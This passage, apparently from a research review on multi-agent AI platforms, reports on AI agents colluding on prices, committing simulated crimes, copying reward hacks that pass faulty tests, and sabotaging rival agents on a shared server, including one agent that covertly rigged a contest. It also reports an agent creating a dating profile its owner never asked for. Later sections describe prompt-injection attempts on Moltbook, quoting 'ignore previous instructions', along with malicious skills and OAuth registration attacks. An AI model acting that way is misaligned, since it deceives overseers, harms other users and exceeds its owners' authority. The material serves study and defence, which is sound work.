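The Oracle also checked for specialisation and concentration, the measures that determined the tier. Firms could score well on both and still overcharge buyers. If each firm makes 30 units of each product, as in the last row of the first table, buyers pay the same $70 as under market division and both firms earn more than under competition, but the tier is 0. The Oracle's check for unusually similar outputs might catch this pattern, but the study's main result would not show it. The results therefore show that outside enforcement reduced market division, but not whether it lowered prices.

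### Coordinated prices outside the laboratory

The best evidence that pricing software can weaken competition between real sellers comes from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that choose the software may differ from those that don't, the researchers used adoption decisions at company headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

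A December 2020 version of the paper by Assad and colleagues reports that margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, in markets with two stations, only if both adopted the software. This pattern points to weaker competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without rivals. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the paper, also conclude that the software may have weakened competition.

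In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues put the rise at 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations had adopted. Reid and colleagues' figure of 36 per cent covers markets with two or three competitors, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Language-model agents can also coordinate on price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, which an operator can't hide without also hiding prices from buyers.

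### A town where nothing enforced the law

Price-fixing is hard to define in terms of single actions, but theft and violence are easier. Researchers used two simulations of a town of agents to compare ways of stopping theft and violence.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first town built at the company Emergence AI. Its agents had jobs, long-term memory and more than 120 tools, and needed to keep up their energy to survive. They could make laws by a 70 per cent vote at the town hall. The software blocked votes cast anywhere else, whatever the agent claimed, but it did not block punches, thefts or arson. The town also had a constitution and a police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that reports to the police had no effect.

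The researchers ran the town for 15 days with different models in charge of its ten agents:

- With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten survived and kept order. According to Fortune (2026), 98 per cent of their votes were in favour of the proposal.
- With Gemini 3 Flash, all ten survived but committed 683 crimes.
- With Grok 4.1 Fast, all ten died within four days, after 183 crimes by Gizmodo's count.
- With GPT-5-mini, there were only two crimes, but all ten died within a week because they neglected to keep themselves alive.
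- With a mixture of models, three survived.

Akkil and colleagues also found that agents on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town, so a platform's mix of users can affect how each agent acts. But the crime totals come from single runs, so they do not show how much chance contributed. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* mentions several runs of each version with similar broad outcomes and gives figures from one representative run, whereas Hyland-Wood and colleagues count only one run per model.

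### Refusing crimes and punishing them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt a smaller version of the town to test enforcement. They chose a Grok model for all ten agents because the original Grok town had been so violent. Four of the agents' 39 tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each of four studies, which together had 79 runs of two or three simulated days each.

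The first study tested recording crimes separately from stopping them. Signing every action without applying any rule to it did not make the town stable in any run. When software also checked each signed action and refused the four crimes, it blocked 87 attempts and no crime took place. One of the three towns with this check still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

The second study compared refusal with punishment. It made crime more rewarding and let agents report offenders at the police station. A report could succeed in one of two ways. Under *witness proof*, the software upheld it with a fixed probability taken from police statistics for New South Wales. Under *record proof*, the software upheld it if the signed crime was in the log.

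| Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Total over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 | 191 |
| Punishment, witness proof | 249 | 18 | 267 |
| Punishment, record proof | 251 | 9 | 260 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Punishment did not restrain Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation, and the total number of crimes was higher than with no enforcement. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, and fewer still when proof was certain. This is only suggestive, because there were just five runs of each kind and they differed widely.

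Few victims reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to report them. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The software upheld 36 of 39 reports (92 per cent) when the proof came from records and 21 of 50 (42 per cent) when it came from witnesses. The three record-based reports it rejected matched no crime. The 42 per cent largely reflects the police statistics that the researchers had put into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how reliable agents are as witnesses. The 92 per cent is more useful because it shows that a complete log can settle any dispute about whether a recorded action happened.

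There were 118 crimes with record proof and 154 with witness proof, and there were fewer with record proof in four of five pairs of runs. But agents in the record-proof runs were also told that a reported crime was always proven, while agents in the witness-proof runs were told only that it might be. This difference in instructions could have caused the difference in crime by itself.

Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in this study. A punished agent typically committed its next crime one simulated hour later. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. An operator that relies on complaints has to protect the people and agents that make them, for example by keeping their names from the accused.

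### When the operator cheats

In all these experiments, an honest program applied the rules. A real operator may have its own agents on the platform or favour a large customer. The fourth study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the party in charge is dishonest.

The researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C had Anchor and three others, while A and B had three each. In one version of the town, C also hosted the platform, which meant it ran the software that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. The other version had no host. Each organisation independently checked every action against the rules, and an action took effect only if both organisations other than the actor's accepted it. A report succeeded only if both organisations other than the accused's found the signed crime in their copies of the record.

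The researchers ran each version five times with an honest C and five times with a dishonest one. The dishonest C followed a script with three cheats:

1. It skipped the check on its own agents, so their crimes went ahead.
2. It deleted those crimes from the log it held.
3. Every four hours, it had one of its agents accuse an innocent agent of A or B.

| | Crimes committed | Genuine complaints upheld | False reports upheld |
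|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | None needed | None made |
| Cheating host | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | None needed | None made |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | None needed | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host upheld 55 false reports, each of which led to the punishment of an innocent agent. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation, whose complaints C also ignored. With the shared record, C declared its agents' crimes valid 79 times, but A and B refused every one.

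These outcomes follow almost directly from the design, as the researchers acknowledge. If C's opinion of its own agents doesn't count, C cannot approve their crimes. The experiment confirms that the software worked as intended against these three cheats. Less predictably, the agents did nothing effective to protect themselves. Agents of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. They did not retaliate, and none proposed removing an agent of C. Neither an operator nor its users can count on the users' agents to notice that the operator has become unfair.

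An honest host prevented crime just as well as the shared record did. With a shared record, participants don't have to trust the host to be honest, but sharing has a drawback that the study did not examine. If every other organisation must accept an action, a single organisation that refused valid actions, or whose server failed, could stop everyone else from acting. A marketplace with thousands of members would probably need a small group of independent checkers and a rule for replacing them.

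Two of the three researchers designed the protocol used for the shared record, and all three designed the system that defines its rules. Registering the studies in advance and publishing the code and data reduces the risk of bias, but no other team has repeated the work yet. The agents all ran on one model and had no means of attacking the protocol. One agent with an unusual profile committed most of the crimes. Refusal also had little downside because the four banned tools had no legitimate use, whereas actions on a marketplace usually have one.

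### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can use a record of everyone's work to detect cheating, but they can also learn from it how to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 pre-registered experiments with six main models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

Each agent had to solve a programming task in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed. Its instructions forbade it to tamper with the tests or write code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and told it to report the problem if it could not finish. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

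When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Once the team's record showed a cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. In another, Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheat's author had received a penalty. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent, but the experiment does not show whether the reversal or the penalty had the effect, because the line included both.

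Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record contained no verdict on the cheat, a warning in the team's chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a later experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unmarked in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it was already marked as accepted. Warnings also slowed the spread of cheating through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after a cheat by one planted agent began to spread, 30 per cent of agents cheated without warnings and 12 per cent with them.

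The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how models rank may depend on the task. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

A similar failure arose without a planted cheat among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how much OpenAI's agents influenced each other in a separate incident.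 Those agents had shared exploits on a message board, but were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

An operator that publishes completed work can reduce this risk by withholding the "accepted" mark until the work passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. It could also hide rejected cheats from other agents, so that they cannot copy them, and keep the full record for investigators. None of these experiments tested this second measure.

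### Agents that settle a conflict themselves

Some conflicts begin without any agent breaking a rule. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, agents on every model tested came to assume the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their code as another agent's.

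The outcome depended on the model. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. Agents that reached a truce often removed their hostile code, apologised and asked a human to decide.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest that the language with the fastest program would win. One agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned them. The contest ended the sabotage, but the agent with the most to gain had shaped its rules, and the losers' users had no say. Agents that negotiate their own rules can reproduce the problem of a biased operator on a small scale.

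The experiment had no platform rules, and all three agents had enough control over the server to lock each other out. An operator could have prevented most of the damage by letting only one agent at a time change the program. The agents' instructions would still have contradicted each other about which language to use, and only the people who wrote them could have resolved that.

### Why fines restrained firms but not Anchor

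The market experiment and the simulated town differed in so many ways that no single cause can explain their opposite results, but several of the differences suggest similar explanations.

The most obvious difference is the size of the expected penalty. In the town, an agent that intimidated another gained 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, and lost 210 if the crime was reported and proven. Since agents reported about a third of crimes, Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate an average penalty of 69 points with record proof and 34 with witness proof. Intimidation therefore remained profitable, so the game-theoretic condition for deterrence was not met. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of cases to make it unprofitable. In the market, the Oracle checked every round without waiting for a complaint, and a firm could lose its entire profit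 for the round for repeated violations.

The agents also had different goals. The firms' instructions were to maximise profit, which fines reduced. Anchor's instructions were to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, not as a setback. A larger penalty in Influence might not have changed this. The decline in crime among the other nine agents, whose profiles did not require conflict, fits this explanation.

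Memory probably mattered less. Each firm saw up to 30 past rounds, its own notes and a fresh statement of its standing, which made penalties hard to overlook. But Anchor commented on being reported, so it knew about the reports too. A reminder helps an agent that wants to avoid the penalty, and Anchor gave no sign of wanting to.

Neither experiment included a principal who bore the loss and could have reconfigured the agent. On a real platform, an operator should therefore notify the principal as well as the agent of any sanctions. If the principal wanted the conflict, the operator would have to remove the agent. Anchor committed 86 per cent of the crimes in the third study, but the town's sanctions left it free to act. Suspending it early could have prevented most of the crimes.

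An operator could separate these explanations by giving the same agents the same goal and varying only the penalty, the chance of detection or the information in the notices. It could run this test with test accounts before relying on fines.

### Harm through permitted actions

Refusal worked in the town because the crimes were actions of a defined type. The software could not determine how a reader would interpret a permitted message. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that their agents could still mislead each other, post hostile messages or agree to act against a third agent, but did not measure how often this happened.

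Suppose a seller's agent falsely writes that three other buyers are interested in a camera. Software cannot tell from the message alone that the claim is false. The platform could replace such claims with a field showing the actual number of offers, but the agent could still make a different false claim in free text. Removing free text would prevent both claims, but it would also prevent honest answers to questions that the platform's fields don't cover.

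Market division, like a price rise that a rival follows, consists of decisions that are lawful on their own, such as making 60 units of one product and none of another. An operator could limit each firm's share of a product, but in the competitive outcome calculated above, the firm with lower costs has 64 per cent of the market. A limit of 60 per cent would punish that firm for being efficient, while two firms could restrict output equally without exceeding it. Investigators need to examine behaviour over many rounds, and by then the affected buyers have paid.

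Automatic checks can also be wrong. In Vaid's experiments, a faulty automatic test decided which code the system accepted. It rejected correct solutions and approved cheats, and other agents then treated the approval as permission. Before operators let software refuse actions automatically, they need to give participants a way to contest the rule itself. Otherwise, an honest agent facing a faulty check can only give up or break the rules.

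## What running platforms have shown: Moltbook and the OpenClaw ecosystem

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. Within a week it had more than a million registered accounts. Unlike the simulated towns and markets, it had real owners, uninvited attackers and no experimenter in charge. It also changed its rules repeatedly in its first six weeks, which gives some evidence of each design decision's effects.

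### How agents joined

The forum works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment, and vote posts up or down. Upvotes on an agent's contributions raise its "karma", a public reputation score. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw and reach Moltbook through a *skill*, a folder of instructions and sometimes code that gives an agent a new ability.

To join, an agent sent one request to the site and received an API key, a secret code it attached to every later post. The owner then claimed the agent by publishing a message on X. The skill also had the agent regularly download a checklist from Moltbook's server and carry out its steps, such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting. This gave the operator unusual influence over agents it had not built, and anyone who took over the checklist would have gained the same influence.

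This procedure did not test whether an agent was using the account, so a person with a key could write a post and send it with a single command. In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a security researcher describes joining by posing as a bot and finding mainly spam and scams.

### The open database

Schlicht has said that he wrote none of the site's code and had AI build it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes what the security firm's researchers found when they browsed the site as ordinary visitors. Within minutes, they came across a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser. Publishing such a key is normal with the database service Moltbook used, as long as the operator also sets rules for which data each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set them, so the key opened the whole database:

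- 1.5 million tokens, each of which let its holder act as the agent it belonged to.
- 35,000 email addresses.
- Private messages from 4,060 conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI's services that agents had sent each other.
- Every post on the site, which a visitor could edit as well as read.

The ability to edit posts was worse than the leak, because an attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post that thousands of agents would read. An attacker could also have used the tokens to take over agents. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of an attacker using a popular agent to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency.

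Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and the repair took four rounds over about three hours. After the second round, its researchers found they could still edit any post. After the third, they found another exposed table with 29,631 more email addresses. Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours and replaced every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents.

### What 88 accounts per owner mean for votes

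Moltbook's database listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz found no limit on registrations, so a short script could have created millions of agents. If every account can vote, one person with 20,000 accounts can outvote 17,000 owners who vote once each. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* argues that an operator with many agents can create the appearance of consensus faster than anyone can check who is behind it.

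The average of 88 agents per owner is probably misleading. The January version of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allowed each X account to claim one agent. If Moltbook enforced this limit, the 17,000 owners had claimed roughly 17,000 agents, and almost all the other accounts had no known owner. This is consistent with the site's June figures, in which 206,839 of 2,895,874 registered agents, or about 7 per cent, had a verified human owner. Wiz did not report whether unclaimed accounts could vote.

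The one-agent rule may also explain why another study seems to contradict Wiz. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) matched agents to 106,916 X accounts, found that all but eight of these accounts controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But the rule alone would produce this pattern, and one person can open many X accounts. In the study, 98.8 per cent of the accounts still had the default profile picture. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviour and found signs of coordination, such as duplicate text or matching names, in 13.7 per cent of 27,269 agents. In the largest case, the same cryptocurrency command was posted 2,411 times under 136 names.

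Moltbook's early vote totals were unreliable. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, recorded 65,306 upvotes for a manifesto calling for humanity's destruction. Zhang, Mei and colleagues recorded a score of 190 for a post with the same title by the same agent. The highest-scoring post in their data had 730,718 points, about 27 for every agent. One agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. In an archive that runs to April, no post scores above 8,014, so Moltbook had probably removed false votes by then.

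### Six changes to the rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They also recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, identified six changes, and compared activity before and after each one.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day per agent | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
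| 8 February | Limits of 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

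They conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not, but their own figures only partly support this. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the stated maximum of three. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 per cent after the ban, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, because other posts declined as well. The sharp fall in March followed a sentence of advice, which is soft guidance.

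The comment limit is the clearest example of the difference between writing a rule and enforcing it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts posted 118,199 comments on 5 February, five days after the limit of 100 a day appeared. Either the server did not enforce the limit or the accounts had a way around it.

The placement of an instruction also seems to have mattered. Moltbook's reference file had long encouraged upvoting, but 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes. When the March checklist made upvoting a step, the share of comments with an upvote rose, but only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. Making replies to an agent's own threads the top priority had no visible effect in the remaining four days of data.

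The puzzle, meant to exclude humans, hid an arithmetic problem in garbled text that a language model can read much faster than a person. But a person can pass the text to a chatbot, so a correct answer proves only that the poster has access to a model. The puzzle may have been more effective against bulk posting. The share of posts that passed verification fell from 60.3 per cent in the week before the change, when some form of check evidently already existed, to 27.6 per cent in the week after. Submissions more than doubled, but if only verified posts became public, the number of public posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. The share of posts flagged as spam still rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent, and looser rules on following took effect at the same time, so the puzzle's own effect is unclear.

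### What Meta changed

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the price. The January terms had made AI agents responsible for the content they posted, and owners responsible only for monitoring them. Digital Today reports that within days of the purchase, new terms made users fully responsible for their agents' actions, stated that agents have no legal rights, and set a minimum age of 13. A user on X reported that Meta had also cancelled every API key, and that owners had to pass human verification and accept the new terms to get a new one.

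The new terms assign responsibility to a party that can be penalized, and verification makes that party easier to find. Whether these changes reduced abuse is unknown. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports no abrupt change in post volume around the date of the purchase, but its data end on 14 April, and post volume is a poor measure of abuse.

### Counting attacks

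Three counts of prompt injection on Moltbook give very different rates.

| Study | Material | Injections flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours | 506 | 2.6% |
| *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 137,014 items | 13,799 | 10.07% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 2,615,098 posts over 78 days | 9,247 | 0.35% |

Part of the difference comes from definitions. Gautam and colleagues searched for 11 text patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", while *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* used seven categories that include attempts to replace an agent's persona. The share of injections also depends on the volume of other posts. By April, 64 per cent of all posts concerned cryptocurrency, which lowered that share without making the site safer.

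A large share of the attempts also came from a few accounts. One account posted 60 of the 506 attempts that Riegler and Gautam counted, and nearly all 60 were copies of a message that asked "AI agents reading this" to upvote it and follow another account. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that one agent was responsible for 27 per cent of injections in a smaller, earlier sample.

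All three studies count attempts. Riegler and Gautam describe the manipulation techniques as effective in their report's abstract, as it appears in Simula's record, but their data are posts and comments, which do not show what agents did after reading them. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many agents read each attempt and how many obeyed. The operator could supply the first number, but the second would often require logs from the agents' owners.

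Replies to attack posts are only weak evidence of whether agents obey them, because an agent may obey without replying, or reply approvingly and do nothing further. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 4.9 per cent of replies as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive, while 17.0 per cent treated the attack as a topic for philosophical discussion.

### How much was human

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents appeared to found a religion, claim consciousness and plot against humanity. Li tried to determine how many of these posts came from agents acting on their own. An agent that follows the checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, but human prompting makes the intervals uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and counted a score below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with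 at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

A serious weakness of the measure is that it can mistake automated posting for human influence. An agent that posts exactly every four hours except during the 44-hour shutdown could have nineteen gaps of four hours and one of 44. It would then score about 1.45 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation leaves the shutdown out. The switch to 30-minute check-ins on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data, would also make an agent that followed the schedule look erratic. Scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-running accounts did so, although they typically left less than four minutes between actions and were plainly automated.

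Li checked the method mainly against the key reset, which should have affected hand-operated and scheduled agents differently. But the paper gives two incompatible accounts of the result. In one, human-influenced agents returned first and made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours. In the other, scheduled agents resumed before their human operators did. The 54.8 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much activity people steered.

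The evidence about particular viral posts is better. Li found that none of six famous themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. One theme, affectionate talk of "my human", repeated wording from Moltbook's skill file. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

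The four accounts that flooded the site on 5 February wrote 32 per cent of all comments in Li's initial data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests one script or a coordinated group. Three of these accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang, Mei and colleagues' data, all of which urged agents to free themselves from human control. Zhang, Mei and colleagues interpret the high scores of such posts as a sign that the platform's ranking amplifies attacks, but vote manipulation by the people behind the accounts is at least as likely an explanation. Riegler, interviewed about his own study in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, also stressed that humans were manipulating the bots, in what looked to him like a sophisticated crypto scam.

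### Whether the agents formed norms

Manik and Wang (2026) give the most hopeful reading in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. They searched 39,026 posts for words that call for action, such as "run", "use" or "should", and found them in 18.4 per cent. Comments on these posts contained warnings such as "unsafe" or "risky" more often than comments on other posts did, and rarely contained insults. They see this as the beginning of self-regulation without moderators. But the word list is so broad that "you should read this poem" would count as an instruction. Discussions of a risky command also tend to contain the word "risky", whether or not anyone is enforcing a rule.

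Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no enforcement. Agents cast 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Most agents did not hold conversations in which norms could form, since 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own threads. Zhang, Mei and colleagues fall between the two positions. They counted nearly 100,000 mentions of governance in nine days, but only 4.1 per cent of interacting pairs replied to each other. They call the result an illusion of sociality.

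*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that about 185,000 agents reproduced many statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few very popular posts and attention that fades over time. A feed that shows everyone the same recent and popular posts could produce these patterns even among agents with no norms.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. There were warnings but almost no penalties. For a norm to exist, warnings would also have to change what agents do next, and none of these results shows whether warned agents stopped. Early warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, so warnings can have this effect. An operator could test this on a live forum by showing a warning to a random half of the agents that open a risky post.

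### The skill registry

OpenClaw's users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. A skill can contain code that reads files and connects to the internet, so installing a stranger's skill is like installing a stranger's program. Fortune (2026) reports that the group OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills that had appeared there within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the user's computer. One reached the registry's front page and tricked people into pasting a command that downloaded scripts to steal data or cryptocurrency. This attack needed no prompt injection because it targeted the agent's owner directly.

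Researchers at Cisco tested another third-party skill and found that it sent data out and injected prompts without the user's knowledge. They criticised the registry for inadequate vetting. These findings show that malicious skills got into the registry, but not what share of all skills were malicious or how many people installed them.

Moltbook gave the ClawHub registry a large audience. Of 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted from posts and comments, 48.4 per cent led to ClawHub's address. They count it as Moltbook infrastructure, but it belongs to a separate project with its own publishing rules. Most of the forum's links appeared in comments, in a pattern typical of automated spam. Links to a registry can expose agents on one operator's platform to weaknesses in another operator's registry, though a link is not evidence that the skill behind it was harmful. Shared skills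 were the most successful route of infection in the AgentWorm tests.

Rewritten attacks got past a skill scanner in those tests, but a sandbox stopped the infection. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, still did not turn its sandbox on automatically.

### Which failures would recur elsewhere

Moltbook was built with unusual carelessness. Its open database was an ordinary web fault that a competent review would have caught, and Wiz had already found similar faults on other sites built with AI. We learn little from it about what agents do on a well-run site. Free registration and worthless votes are more informative, because any platform that lets people freely create many accounts would have the same problem, however well it protected its database.

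Platforms with better security have had different problems. Meta's Muse gave out a seller's address in Toronto and kept luxury goods reserved for hours. No one had broken in. In each case, the agent used actions the platform allowed, but in a way its owner or the shop had not expected.

A similar failure occurred in February on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents create profiles and talk to each other on behalf of people. Jack Luo, a computer science student, had told his OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for agents. He later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. The news agency AFP also found a profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. Verifying that each account had a real owner would not have prevented either case, since Luo did own his agent. To prevent them, the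 site would have had to ask the person in each profile before publishing it.

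## Surveys of current practice and the duties set by guidance and law

Moltbook's failures became known because anyone could read the forum. Most organisations run their agents out of public view, so evidence about ordinary practice comes from interviews, product documents and scans of the internet.

### Agents that meet without a plan

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and found that agents were used mainly in two ways. Inside companies, agents wrote code, researched questions and arranged meetings, and a person or an automatic test could check the result. With customers, agents did narrow, high-volume jobs, such as using a fixed handbook to answer questions. When a customer-facing system had several agents, one typically passed the whole case to the next, so often only one was active at a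 time.

Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. But agents that serve different employees can already interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase, and consumers' agents had begun to use services built for people. A company can therefore end up with a multi-agent system that nobody designed or tested as one. The study's acknowledgements list ten people for these consultations, so its findings reflect how a few insiders saw an early market and cannot be used to estimate percentages.

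Larger surveys mostly measure adoption and plans. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a Deloitte finding that 74 per cent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21 per cent reported a mature model for governing them. These companies rated their own governance, and one that calls it mature may still be unable to tell which of its agents made a payment.

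### What developers disclose

For the index, Staufer and colleagues selected 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025 and recorded 45 facts about each from public documents, without testing the agents themselves. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank. The share of blanks was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66 per cent, and lowest for chat assistants, at 44 per cent. Only four agents had a published safety report covering the whole agent and not just its underlying model. The researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the 30 agents.

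A blank entry means that the researchers found no public information, so the developer may have done work it did not publish. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23 per cent replied, and only four companies provided substantive comments. The data also predate the rapid spread of OpenClaw in early 2026.

The entries on identification matter most to an operator. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were AI. Seven published stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The luxury shop whose handbags Muse reserved for hours could not have relied on recognising agents, so any limit on renewing reservations would have to apply to every customer.

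Agents also had few common ways to communicate with each other. Twenty of the 30 supported MCP for connecting to tools, but only six, all business products, supported A2A.

### What audits of tool servers found

MCP servers are easier to study because anyone on the internet can contact many of them. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted 28,715 candidate addresses and confirmed 7,973 live servers. About 41 per cent of these let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of a random sample of these open servers were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one let any visitor query more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

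Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. On 97 per cent of them, the flaws involved *dynamic client registration*, which lets an unknown program register itself with the server. If the server's checks are too weak, an attacker can register a program with a return address they control, trick a user into approving it, and receive the code that gives access to the user's account.

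The researchers selected the 119 servers from 2,428 that used OAuth. They kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because they could not automate tests of the others. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. This process probably excluded the best-protected servers, so the finding that all 119 had a flaw may not hold for those left out.

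In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested servers' behaviour more broadly. Over four rounds in July 2026, he confirmed 640 servers, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Almost 92 per cent of the tested servers did not use OAuth, but some of these may still have restricted access, since 29 per cent of servers in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample relied on fixed keys or tokens instead. The sample may also overrepresent weak servers, because an outside tester can get furthest with servers that let anyone connect.

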